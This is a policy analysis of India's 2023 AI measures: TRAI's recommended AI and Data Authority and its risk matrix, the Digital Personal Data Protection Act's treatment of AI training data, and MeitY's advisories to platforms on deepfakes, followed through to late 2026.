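# India's AI policy in 2023: the proposed AI regulator, the data protection act, the deepfake advisories and the Global Partnership on AI

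## The starting position and the telecom regulator's proposal for an AI authority (July 2023)

India began and ended 2023 without a law on artificial intelligence (AI), but four measures that year bore on how companies could build and use AI there. In July the telecom regulator recommended a statutory AI authority. In August Parliament passed the country's first general law on personal data. In November and December the IT ministry wrote to online platforms about deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings of people made or altered with AI. In December the members of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that India was about to lead, also adopted a declaration in New Delhi.

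### Who makes AI policy, and with what force

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI, data protection and online platforms. The Department of Telecommunications, in the separate Ministry of Communications, licenses phone companies. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) regulates those companies and advises the government on telecom policy. NITI Aayog, the central government's think tank, wrote a national AI strategy in 2018 but has no regulatory powers.

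These bodies' publications differ in legal force. An act of Parliament binds everyone within its scope. Rules that ministries make under an act are also binding, though a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond its parent act. A ministry can use an advisory to tell companies how it interprets their existing duties, but not to create new ones. Under the TRAI Act of 1997, the government is free to ignore TRAI's recommendations.

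On 5 April 2023 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament in a written reply that the government was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. By June the ministry sounded less certain, and its junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that India would regulate AI on the basis of user harm. The expected vehicle was the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the Information Technology Act of 2000, but the ministry had published no bill by July, when the telecom regulator, TRAI, recommended a statutory body to regulate AI. Analytics India Magazine's *TRAI Announces Statutory Body To Regulate AI, Digital India Act Awaited* correctly described the act as awaited but overstated the role of TRAI, which could only recommend such a body.

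### From telecom networks to every sector

The proposal began on 6 June 2019, when the Department of Telecommunications asked TRAI how AI and big data could improve service quality, spectrum management, and the security and reliability of networks. The question's wording came from the National Digital Communications Policy of 2018. TRAI replied on 20 July 2023 with its *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023), which also included a plan for AI in hospitals, banks, schools and police work.

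TRAI's consultation paper of 5 August 2022 had already looked beyond telecoms. It asked whether AI needed an authority for telecoms alone or a common one for all sectors, and whether such a body would require a new law. Judging from practice abroad, TRAI was already inclined to think a new law necessary. The idea of an AI authority predated ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, but the urgency of the final text was probably a reaction to the chatbot. Twenty-two stakeholders sent comments, one sent a counter-comment, and TRAI held an open discussion online on 17 February 2023.

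In a covering letter to the Ministry of Communications, TRAI (2023) explained that it had widened its scope because AI also affects healthcare, finance, transport, education and farming, so a framework for telecoms alone would not be enough. This argument has some merit, since a phone company and a bank may well buy the same fraud-detection software. But the wider scope left TRAI advising a telecom ministry on matters that the ministry did not control.

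To justify regulation, TRAI pointed to biased systems, decisions that nobody can explain, surveillance, and disinformation, including deepfakes. It also cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. It quoted at length from the open letter of March 2023 in which thousands of signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. TRAI did not endorse a pause, but it concluded that the government should make a regulatory framework immediately because the effects of AI were uncertain and could reach very large numbers of people.

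TRAI considered industry codes inadequate because the government cannot enforce them, outsiders struggle to check whether companies comply, and the public gets less assurance than it would from ordinary regulation. It quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said in 2020 that he knew of no industry that had successfully regulated itself entirely.

Sector-by-sector regulation was harder for TRAI to dismiss because the think tank NITI Aayog had recommended it in its 2021 work on responsible AI. NITI Aayog wanted existing regulators to keep overseeing AI in their own fields. Scrutiny would rise with the risk of harm, companies could regulate themselves where the risk was low, and an advisory Council for Ethics and Technology would help the regulators with policy. TRAI replied that many risks fall outside the jurisdiction of any existing agency. Its examples were relationships between humans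 and machines, biased algorithms, and "existential risks from future super-intelligence".

These examples vary in strength. A banking regulator can in principle deal with a biased lending model without a new body. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, does fall outside the remit of every sector regulator, but TRAI's plan had few means of addressing it, because it classified AI by use rather than capability and put chatbots in the low-risk class. TRAI also described no Indian case in which an existing regulator had failed to deal with a harm from AI. This weakened its proposal, since some of those it consulted had said that new rules should require a demonstrated gap in existing ones. Its only argument specific to India was that the state delivers so many services digitally that a fault in the technology would affect a great many citizens.

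### AIDAI and the risk matrix

TRAI named its proposed regulator the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India (AIDAI). It would make regulations on the responsible use of AI, define the principles that different uses must meet, and ensure that developers applied those principles at every stage from design to monitoring after release. It would also write model governance frameworks and ethical codes for organisations to adopt, and could run sandboxes, where companies test AI products in controlled settings.

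A longer list of twelve functions was only advisory, and eight of them concern data, including which records to digitise first, how public bodies and companies should share data and earn money from it, and how to bring state governments into a national data policy. The list focuses on data because AIDAI was based on an earlier proposal, the statutory Data Digitization and Monetization Council that TRAI had recommended in November 2022. TRAI now proposed to rename that council AIDAI and add the regulation of AI to its work.

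TRAI gave much less thought to enforcement. It wrote that nobody should be allowed to deploy a high-risk system without being fully sure that it was safe and ethical, but it listed no power for AIDAI to inspect a company, fine it or order a system's withdrawal. The only enforcement task it listed for AIDAI was to monitor the enforcement framework and make recommendations on it. AIDAI might have written such powers into its regulations if Parliament had authorised it to.

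TRAI also wanted an advisory Multi Stakeholder Body alongside the proposed regulator, with up to sixteen members: six from government departments, four from industry, two academics, a lawyer, a cybersecurity expert and at most two others. The proposal reserved no seat for consumer or civil rights groups. MeitY would become the ministry responsible for AI, and AIDAI would have to consult openly on all its regulatory decisions and recommendations.

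TRAI wanted India to work with other governments towards a global agency for the development, standardisation and responsible use of AI. It quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. It also cited India's standing in the G20 and in the Global Partnership on AI, though it named India as the partnership's chair a year too early.

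TRAI suggested a matrix, for AIDAI to develop, that would determine how strictly the authority treated a given system. It has five rows, one for each AI principle of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries: inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Its two columns are for high-risk and low-risk uses, and a tick marks each principle that applies.

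A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants would fall into TRAI's high-risk class. The matrix gives a system dealing with public health as its example of high risk, but elsewhere in the text TRAI puts the granting and refusal of credit in the same class. The bank would therefore have to comply with all five principles before switching the system on. For fairness, it would have to look for bias in its data, since, as TRAI warned, data on creditworthiness can reflect caste, gender and income. Transparency, in the OECD's wording, means that a rejected applicant can learn in plain terms which factors counted and can challenge the result. The system would also have to keep working properly under foreseeable misuse, and the bank would be accountable for it. TRAI did not explain what "inclusive growth" would require of a single lender, which is much harder to specify.

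In the matrix, a chatbot has a tick only for transparency. Its operator would presumably have to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, but the matrix contains no duty to make the answers safe or take responsibility for them. This seems about right for a shop's chatbot that reports delivery times, but a customer might also ask it about chest pain. TRAI defined its high-risk example by subject (health) and its low-risk example by form (a chatbot), and gave no rule for a system that fits both.

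TRAI had not settled the number of classes either. In the passage before the matrix, it described three, with chatbots in the middle, limited-risk class and few or no rules for the lowest. The scheme closely resembles the European Union's draft AI Act, which TRAI had reviewed, but omits the European class of uses too dangerous to allow.

### The objections

TRAI also asked to be the independent authority it had called for. It argued that too many statutory bodies create confusion, so the government should entrust AIDAI's work to TRAI "with suitable modifications in the TRAI Act". Its press release of the same day (TRAI, 2023) set out AIDAI's functions in full but left out this request.

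The request had some merit. TRAI already existed, had a statutory basis and was used to consulting in public, and amending one act may be quicker than building an institution. But its experience was in telecoms, not in medicine, lending or policing, and it would have worked under the telecom department for networks and under MeitY for AI. TRAI also had an institutional interest in the outcome. MeitY was then planning an Indian Data Management Office to standardise how the government handles its data, and TRAI argued that an independent statutory body should do that work instead. Together, the two recommendations would have moved a good part of MeitY's data policy to TRAI.

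Many of those consulted had wanted no new regulator, or had wanted to wait. Some argued that the risks were common to any digital business that uses data, that it was too early to prescribe remedies, and that the market should decide how AI spread. One wanted the regulator to act only after a demonstrable market failure that hurt consumers and was clearly caused by bias in AI or big data. Another preferred a coordination mechanism to a regulatory body. Other respondents favoured rules for high-risk uses, and one wanted a common body for all sectors. TRAI did not name the respondents and mostly attributed their views to "some" or "many", so it is hard to tell from its summary how the twenty-two divided.

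Many respondents also wanted a data protection law before any framework for sharing data for AI. TRAI agreed that such a law was essential (Parliament passed one the next month) but saw no reason for the AI authority to wait. A few respondents had suggested that an expert body without statutory powers draw up principles for AI. TRAI took up the idea but proposed that the body advise a statutory regulator.

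Nasscom, the software industry's association, resisted the plan after publication. It wanted the government to put more effort into updating existing rules and into the capacity to enforce them, according to *TRAI recommends formation of independent authority to regulate AI*, a report in the telecom trade press. MeitY, whose cooperation mattered most, did not take up the proposal. It was planning its own legislation, the Digital India Bill, and Business Standard wrote in its 1 August editorial, *Risk-based framework* (2023), that it still expected the ministry to introduce similar norms through that bill.

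### What came of the proposal by December 2026

In August 2025, two years after TRAI published its recommendations, its chairman said the government was still reviewing them, according to the trade report *TRAI's AI recommendations under government review*. He cited MeitY's projects with research institutes on testing AI systems as a sign that the government took the issue seriously.

MeitY chose a different structure three months later, when it unveiled the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Some sources, such as IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), give the date as February 2026, when the Press Information Bureau (2026) issued an explainer on the guidelines. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) combine seven broad principles with recommendations under six headings: infrastructure,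 capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. An action plan sorts the work into short-, medium- and long-term steps.

MeitY disagreed with TRAI on the question TRAI had pressed hardest. BestMediaInfo's *MeitY’s new AI Governance guidelines set seven sutras and a six-pillar framework* reported MeitY's conclusion that India did not need a separate AI law at this stage but had to enforce existing laws consistently. Instead of a regulator, the guidelines provide for a permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. The government's principal scientific adviser chairs it, according to the law firm JSA (2025). A Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group, and an AI Safety Institute does research, assesses risks, tests safety and drafts standards. According to the summary in Vikaspedia's *India AI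 Governance Guidelines*, sector regulators keep the power to enforce, and a company's liability should depend on its function, the level of risk and the care it took. This approach is much closer to NITI Aayog's 2021 position than to AIDAI.

TRAI has since acted as a sector regulator. On 30 October 2026 it released draft guidelines to apply the national AI guidelines to telecom networks and services only. IANS gave 27 November as the deadline for comments. With the board's approval, operators such as Reliance Jio and Bharti Airtel would each set up an AI Governance and Safety Committee under a senior executive to review the company's AI systems at least once every financial year. *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) explains that operators would also classify their systems as high, medium or low risk by their importance to the network and their possible effect on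 consumers. Software that manages network traffic could rank high because a wrong decision might cut off mobile service in an area, while a chatbot for routine queries would probably rank lower.

The draft is more specific than the 2023 plan about who is responsible for a failure. Operators would be responsible for the AI they use, even when they buy it from a vendor, and would have to report serious failures to TRAI, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026).

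In July 2026 MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that existing laws had dealt with the first problems AI raised but that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks changed (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). On 8 October Vaishnaw, still IT minister, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He put safety first, singled out deepfakes, and expected industry to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks. He said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that India needed a "techno-legal solution" (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). The paper was also to cover skills and inclusion (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026).

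Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, telling a conference in New Delhi that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). In April 2023 he had told Parliament that the government was not considering one. He had not yet published any text showing whether the law would create a regulator like AIDAI or leave enforcement to existing regulators. The month he had allowed for the consultation paper ended in early November, but the paper was still delayed on 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

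## The Digital Personal Data Protection Act and what it meant for AI (August 2023)

Less than three weeks after TRAI published its recommendations, Parliament passed the data protection law that many of TRAI's respondents had wanted in place first. The law had taken six years. In August 2017 the Supreme Court held in the *Puttaswamy* case that privacy is a fundamental right, and in July 2018 an expert committee under a retired judge, B. N. Srikrishna, delivered a draft bill. The government introduced its own version in December 2019 but withdrew it in August 2022, after a parliamentary committee proposed 81 amendments. MeitY published a much shorter draft that November. The government introduced the final bill in the lower house on 3 August 2023, both houses had passed it by 9 August, and the president gave assent on 11 August.

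### How the Act works

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) has only 44 sections. It regulates the "data fiduciary", any person, company or public body that decides why and how to process personal data. It protects the "data principal", the individual whom the data describes. Under section 4, a fiduciary may process personal data only with the principal's consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" in section 7.

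Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it extends only to data that the stated purpose requires. If a telemedicine app asks for a user's phone contacts and the user agrees, the consent still does not cover the contacts, because the app does not need them to provide the medical service. Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it, and in a dispute the fiduciary must prove that it obtained consent properly.

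Most of the nine legitimate uses concern the state, court orders, emergencies and employment. One covers data that people volunteer for a particular purpose, such as a phone number a customer gives a pharmacy to get a receipt. The list has no equivalent of the European Union's "legitimate interests" ground, which lets a company process data without consent if its interests outweigh those of the people concerned. AI developers in Europe rely on that ground for training. In India, a private developer will usually need consent for training data that the Act covers.

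Fiduciaries must also keep data secure, report breaches, answer grievances and erase data once it has served its purpose or the person withdraws consent. The Act does not settle what erasure means for a model already trained on the data. If a person withdraws consent, the developer would have to delete their record from its training set, but could argue that it may keep the model because withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

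Data principals can ask for a summary of their data and of what the fiduciary does with it, have the data corrected or erased, and nominate someone to exercise their rights after they die. The rights to a summary, correction and erasure apply only to data that people consented to share or volunteered. An employee, for example, cannot use these rights for data that the firm processes on the employment ground.

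The Data Protection Board of India is to enforce the Act. It can summon witnesses, inspect documents, issue binding directions and impose fines, and appeals go to the telecom appellate tribunal. It acts on complaints, breach reports, government references and court orders, and the Act does not list a power to open a case on its own initiative. Section 40 leaves rule-making to the central government, so the Board cannot set general conditions for training AI on personal data. Under TRAI's plan, AIDAI would have made its own regulations.

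The Act's highest penalty, up to 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion rupees, or about US$30 million in 2023), is for failing to take reasonable security measures. Failing to report a data breach and breaking the provisions on children each carry up to 200 crore. Processing data without consent falls under a catch-all category capped at 50 crore (about US$6 million), a small sum for a large AI company. European fines can rise with a company's worldwide turnover. The Board may fine only for a "significant" breach of the Act, and the money goes to the government. Victims get no compensation under the Act, which will also repeal the provision of the Information Technology Act that allows it.

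### The provisions that matter for AI

The Act does not mention AI, but it defines processing as any wholly or partly automated operation on digital personal data, including collection, storage and use. This definition is broad enough to cover both training and running a model.

Section 3(c)(ii) is the most important provision for developers. It excludes from the Act any personal data that the data principal has made public, or that someone else has published under a legal duty. The exclusion applies regardless of purpose or scale. A company that collects a million people's own public posts therefore has no duties to them under the Act, including any duty to keep the data reasonably secure.

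Section 8(3) requires a fiduciary to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use the data for a decision affecting the data principal, or to pass it to another fiduciary. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI would therefore need correct incomes and repayment histories. The section might also cover a wrong credit score that one lender passes to another, since a score is also data about an identifiable person. But it does not cover unfair results that a model produces from accurate data, for instance by using an address as a stand-in for caste.

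Section 9 protects everyone under eighteen. Fiduciaries need a parent's verifiable consent to process a child's data, and may not track children, monitor their behaviour, target advertising at them or process their data in ways likely to harm their well-being. The Act does not define behavioural monitoring, which could well include a chatbot adapting to a teenager's past conversations. MeitY's later rules let educational institutions track pupils for teaching and safety, which probably permits a school to use an AI tutor. The legal position is less certain for a company that sells the same tutor directly to families.

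Section 10 lets the government designate "significant" data fiduciaries based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data and the risk to people's rights, electoral democracy or public order. These companies must appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor, and must periodically assess the risks of their processing. This is the closest the Act comes to the risk classes TRAI wanted for uses of AI. Because the Act classifies companies instead, a small firm with a dangerous product might escape designation.

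The exemptions in section 17 are wide:

- **Research.** The Act does not apply to processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics if it meets prescribed standards and nobody uses the data for a decision about a particular person. The exemption is not limited to universities or non-commercial work, so an AI company could argue that training a model is research. The argument would be weaker for a product already on sale, but the Act does not define research.
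- **Start-ups.** The government can excuse chosen fiduciaries, including start-ups, from giving notice, ensuring accuracy, erasing data and answering access requests. A lending start-up could thus lose the one duty that bears directly on its automated decisions.
- **The state.** The government can exempt any public agency entirely, on grounds such as security and public order. Separately, most duties fall away for anyone processing data to prevent or investigate crime, which would cover much police use of facial recognition.

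Section 17(5) goes further and lets the government exempt any fiduciary from any provision for a specified period. The government can use this power for five years after the section takes effect, which means until May 2032 on the current timetable.

### No right to an explanation

The Act gives no one a right to contest an automated decision or have it explained. European law restricts decisions made by software alone that seriously affect someone, and it generally lets that person demand human review. A rejected loan applicant in India could ask for a summary of the bank's processing of her data and might discover that software had scored her. She could correct a wrong income figure, but she could not use the Act to find out which factors counted against her or to make a human reconsider.

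Earlier drafts had come a little closer to regulating AI. The 2019 bill counted the denial of a service after an "evaluative decision" about a person as a harm, and the parliamentary committee wanted fiduciaries to publish information about the fairness of their algorithms. MeitY dropped both ideas from its 2022 draft.

### A blog post, a photograph and a public register

Suppose the Act's main provisions are in force and a developer in Bengaluru scrapes three items to train a model: a blogger's post about her own life, a photograph of a man that his friend posted on social media, and an entry in the register of company directors, which the law requires to be public.

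The Act does not cover the blog post. This exclusion is deliberate, since the Act's own illustration is a blogger who puts her personal data on social media. The developer needs no consent, though copyright law and the website's terms may still apply. If the post also describes the blogger's sister, the Act still protects the sister's data because the sister did not publish it.

The Act covers the photograph if the man is identifiable. He did not make it public, unless he asked his friend to post it, which would count as causing its publication. None of the Act's legitimate uses applies, since he gave the developer no data. The developer would have to send him a notice and get his consent, or a parent's if he were a child. Otherwise, it could leave the picture out, alter it so that he is no longer identifiable, or rely on the research exemption. Even if the developer had collected the picture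 years earlier, it would need a ground for keeping it, because storage is also processing.

The register entry is outside the Act because the law requires the registrar to publish it. The Act would cover a list of names that a public body had put online by choice, and the developer would need consent or another legal ground to use it.

A scraper usually cannot distinguish these cases because the photograph looks much like a self-portrait. Working out who posted a picture, and whether the subject agreed, may require more personal data than the picture contains. The man in the photograph therefore has strong legal protection that is difficult to enforce.

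The November 2022 draft would have treated all three items alike. It deemed people to have consented to the processing of their publicly available personal data where this was necessary in the public interest, whoever had published the data. But the law would still have covered the data, so a developer would have had to secure it. The final text restricts developers less on the blog post and the register, and more on the photograph.

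This complicates TRAI's July 2023 statement that the coming law would apply to AI developers. TRAI was right that a developer who chooses the data and the purpose of training is a data fiduciary. India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026) likewise treats the Act as part of the compliance framework for companies that use AI. But much of the data that developers scrape falls under the Act's public-data exclusion. The Act also covers a foreign developer only if its processing is connected with offering goods or services to people in India, so it probably covers training abroad for a chatbot sold there.

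### The objections and the government's replies

Critics objected most to the state's privileges under the Act. Besides the exemptions, section 7 allows public bodies to process data without consent to perform any legal function, and to reuse data from one benefit scheme for another. Chakravarty (2026), in *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law*, treats this processing without consent as the law's central defect. The *Puttaswamy* judgment requires the state to show that an intrusion on privacy is lawful, necessary and proportionate, but section 17(2)(a) contains no proportionality test. Ministers replied that the state would need such data only in exceptional circumstances, such as pandemics, natural disasters and threats to national security. But section 7 already provides for epidemics and disasters, so those examples do little to justify exempting whole agencies.

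The Board's independence is also in doubt. Section 28 describes it as an independent body, and the government must give members a hearing before removing them. But the government appoints the members for renewable two-year terms. It is also one of the largest data fiduciaries they will judge. The 2025 rules added selection committees with two outside experts each, but officials outnumber the experts three to two on the committee for the chairperson, and the government makes the final choice. Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, warns that creating a regulator by statute does not necessarily make it independent.

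Section 44(3) of the Act amended the Right to Information Act of 2005, under which citizens can request government records. Officials could previously withhold personal information only if it had no bearing on public activity or if releasing it would invade privacy without justification, and they still had to release it if the larger public interest required. They may now withhold any information that "relates to personal information". The government says the change brings the 2005 law into line with the right to privacy, and that section 8(2) of that law still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm. Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* described the amendment as barring disclosure about public officials even in the public interest. That description overlooks section 8(2), although the amendment does give officials a simpler ground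 for refusing requests.

Critics of scraping argued that people who post for friends or customers do not agree to train a commercial model or fill a facial recognition database. The government's answer has to be inferred from the bill. Its statement of objects, which Vaishnaw signed on 19 July 2023, does not discuss public data, but it presents both processing and protecting personal data as needs of the digital economy. That supports some exemption for public data, but it does not explain why a scraper should be exempt even from the duty to keep the data secure.

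### From the 2025 rules to December 2026

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) took more than two years to make the Act operational. It published draft rules in January 2025 and, according to the Press Information Bureau, received 6,915 responses. MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) are dated 13 November, though the bureau gives the date as 14 November. The rules and the sections of the Act take effect in three phases.

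The provisions that set up the Board took effect immediately, as did the change to the Right to Information Act, which limits access to public records. Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give, review and withdraw their consents in one place, followed a year later. Nearly everything else starts in May 2027, according to the timetable in Mondaq, including the public-data exclusion, the duties of fiduciaries, the rights of data principals and the fines. The limit on public records therefore took effect eighteen months before the privacy rights that were meant to justify it, and as of December 2026 no AI developer yet has to obtain consent under the Act.

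Rule 13(3) contains the only duty to check algorithms. Significant data fiduciaries must take care to verify that their technical measures, "including algorithmic software", are not likely to endanger the rights of data principals. The rule covers software for operations such as hosting, displaying, modifying, publishing, storing or sharing personal data, which clearly includes a social media feed. It does not list training or automated decisions, and because the Act gives no right against an unfair decision, a biased scoring model might pass the check. The companies must also assess their data processing and undergo an audit every twelve months, and the significant findings go to the Board.

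Under the rules, developers who rely on the research exemption must use only necessary data, keep it secure, make reasonable efforts to ensure it is accurate, and delete it when it is no longer needed for the research. They do not have to notify the people whose data they use.

The government made a further change in 2026 through an order under section 43, which lets it remove difficulties in applying the Act. The order clarified the duty to audit and consent for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

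The Board still has no members. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026 but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to an official quoted in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The government also announced that day that companies could apply to become consent managers, IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported. Those applications go to the Board. Chaudhary's *India's Data Protection Board* (2026) reported that courts had meanwhile begun to refer litigants to it.

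The law also faces challenges in the Supreme Court. At a hearing on its change to the Right to Information Act, the judges spoke of a careful balance between access to information and privacy, Roy reported in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* In October 2026 a group of news publishers brought a separate petition. Their counsel argued that the Act amounts to censorship before publication because it lacks the exemption for journalism that the 2019 bill contained, Roy and Chatterjee reported in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*. Without an exemption, a reporter investigating a politician could need the politician's consent to process unpublished personal data.

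On 27 October the Court asked the government to respond to the publishers' request for a stay and listed the case with the earlier petitions for 17 November (Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026)). Vaishnaw replied the next day that the government did not intend to curtail press freedom, and he invited editors to discuss their concerns (Hindustan Times' *Vaishnaw seeks open discussions with editors on DPDP concerns* (2026)).

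While these cases were pending, MeitY turned to data that developers cannot scrape. On 31 October 2026 its secretary, S. Krishnan, launched a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) explains that DEPA is meant to let start-ups, researchers and companies train models on data from hospitals, banks and public agencies. The data holders would set contractual limits on use, and training would run in a controlled computing environment with privacy safeguards, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). For example, a hospital could contribute scans to a diagnostic model without handing over copies.

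The handbook is guidance, so it cannot override the Act. From May 2027, the hospital will still need its patients' consent to the training, unless it can rely on the research exemption or remove whatever makes them identifiable.

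## The ministry's advisories on deepfakes (November and December 2023)

A fake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread on Indian social media in early November 2023, when the duties in the new data protection act were still years from taking effect. MeitY relied instead on older law, which already required online platforms to remove some kinds of content, and sent the platforms two advisories about that law before the end of the year.

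### Two letters in seven weeks

Someone had put Mandanna's face on the body of Zara Patel, a British-Indian woman who had posted the original video on Instagram. Outlook Business reported that Mandanna said the video made her afraid for herself and for others. MeitY wrote to the large platforms the next day, 7 November. It had sent them a similar warning in February. Chandrasekhar, the junior minister, called the new letter the second in six months, although February was almost nine months earlier.

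On 17 November Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned journalists in New Delhi about deepfakes and mentioned a video that appeared to show him dancing. Indian fact-checkers found that the clip he probably meant was real footage of a lookalike.

Vaishnaw met the platforms on 23 November and promised new regulation within weeks, possibly with penalties for both the makers of deepfakes and the platforms that carried them. Chandrasekhar met them the next day and gave them seven days to align their terms of use with the existing rules. Vaishnaw's regulation did not appear that year. On 26 December MeitY sent a second advisory, this time to every online intermediary, and said it would amend the rules "if and when required", according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023).

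### How a platform loses its protection

Under Indian law, a service that carries or hosts other people's content is an intermediary. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives intermediaries a "safe harbour", which means they are not liable for what their users post. To keep this protection, an intermediary must, among other things, follow the due diligence requirements in the IT Rules of 2021, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*.

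Rule 3(1)(b) lists eleven kinds of prohibited content. An intermediary must ban them in its terms of use and make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting them. The clauses most relevant to deepfakes are (v), which covers misinformation, and (vi), which covers impersonation. Neither mentions AI, so they cover a face pasted in by hand as well as one generated by a model.

If an intermediary breaks the rules, rule 7 removes its safe harbour and exposes it to punishment under any other law that applies. Chandrasekhar said that rule 7 "empowers aggrieved individuals to take platforms to court", but this overstates the rule's effect. It removes a defence but creates no offence and sets no fine, so a victim or prosecutor must still show that the platform broke some other law. The wording also leaves unclear whether a platform that mishandles one video loses protection for that video or for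 everything it hosts.

The November advisory also cited section 66D of the Information Technology Act, which punishes cheating by personation with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about US$1,200). This offence fits a fraudster who imitates a relative's voice to get money better than it fits Mandanna's case. Cheating in Indian criminal law generally means deceiving someone into acting to their own harm, and the video deceived its viewers rather than Mandanna. The Delhi police opened a case under the provisions on forgery, identity theft and violation of privacy. In January 2024 they arrested a man from Andhra Pradesh who, they said, had made the video to gain followers for a fan page.

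### Twenty-four hours or thirty-six

The ministry's statement, reprinted in FinTech BizNews' *Govt’s advisory to social media intermediaries to remove deepfakes* (2023), gave platforms 36 hours to act. IANS's *Rashmika deepfake video* and South First's *Union government issues advisory to social media companies* (2023), which quoted an official source, both reported a 24-hour deadline.

The rules set both deadlines, for different situations. Under rule 3(2)(b), a platform had 24 hours to act on a complaint from the person shown, or their representative, about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including "artificially morphed images". Under rule 3(1)(d), it had 36 hours to obey a court order or a government notice. The extracts of that rule in a Government of Sikkim (2026) document do not mention complaints from users. A third deadline, 72 hours, applied to most other complaints about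 prohibited content, such as one from a viewer who recognised a deepfake of a stranger.

MeitY's statement did not distinguish between these deadlines. It told platforms to remove deepfakes within 36 hours of any report, and Chandrasekhar specified a report from "either a user or government authority". The letter itself may have been more accurate, since The Quint's *Rashmika Mandanna deepfake row centre issues advisory to social media platforms* and other press accounts mention rule 3(2)(b) and its 24-hour limit. But the confusion continued in MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), a written answer to Parliament in February, which applied the 36-hour limit to complaints from impersonated people and then, two items later, gave 24 hours for the same complaints. A victim could still insist on 24 hours, because the ministry's misstatement could not change the deadline in the rules.

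### One deepfake, from complaint to court

Suppose a teacher in Pune finds a video on a social media platform in December 2023 with her face on another woman's body. Once she complains to the platform's grievance officer, the platform has 24 hours to take the video down. If it does, it keeps its safe harbour. She can still go to the police about whoever made the video. If a stranger has uploaded a copy from another account, she will probably have to complain again.

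If the grievance officer decides that the video is harmless parody, or does not answer, the complainant can appeal online to a Grievance Appellate Committee, whose members the central government appoints. The committee can order the platform to remove the video. She could also ask a court for an order, or the police could send a notice if they had the authority. The 36-hour limit would apply in either case.

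If the platform ignores her complaint, it breaks rule 3(2)(b) and loses its safe harbour under rule 7. She can then sue the platform or ask the police to investigate, but she may not win. The offence of forgery to harm someone's reputation, which MeitY mentioned to Parliament, requires intent, and a company that merely neglected a complaint may not have had any. The main threat to a large platform is having to defend many such cases in courts across the country without safe harbour.

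### What the December advisory added

Most of the December advisory concerned what platforms tell their users. According to BOOM's *MeitY Directs Social Media Platforms To Adhere To IT Rules*, platforms were to explain the prohibited content in clear language when users first registered, and remind them of it "at every instance of login" and whenever they uploaded or shared something. Platforms also had to warn users about criminal penalties and state in their terms of service that platforms must report legal violations to the police.

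MeitY told Parliament that, beyond the notices, platforms also had to identify and remove misinformation and impersonation (including deepfakes), make reporting simple, and obey the appellate committees. The advisory also covered advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps, which have little to do with deepfakes.

The advisory had three large gaps. It did not require anyone to label AI-generated content, so a convincing but lawful fake could circulate unlabelled. It put no duty on companies that make AI tools, unless they were also intermediaries. And it did not define a deepfake. MeitY described deepfakes to Parliament as misinformation "powered by AI", which would leave out a fake that deceives nobody but still humiliates the person in it. The video that worried Modi was the opposite case, since it misled people but was not a deepfake.

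### Could a letter create duties?

In both advisories, MeitY warned platforms that they could lose safe harbour if they did not comply. Critics replied that a ministry cannot create legal duties by letter. The ministry published a press release on the December advisory but, as JURIST noted, declined to share the letter itself, which made the full text hard to examine.

Both sides were partly right. A platform that left up a morphed video after a victim's complaint would lose its protection, but this was because of rule 3(2)(b), which already applied before the letter. Where MeitY asked for more than the rules did, its threat was much weaker. The best example is the reminder at every login, because the IT Rules then required platforms to inform users of their terms only at least once a year. A platform that followed that rule and ignored the advisory would have had a good defence in court.

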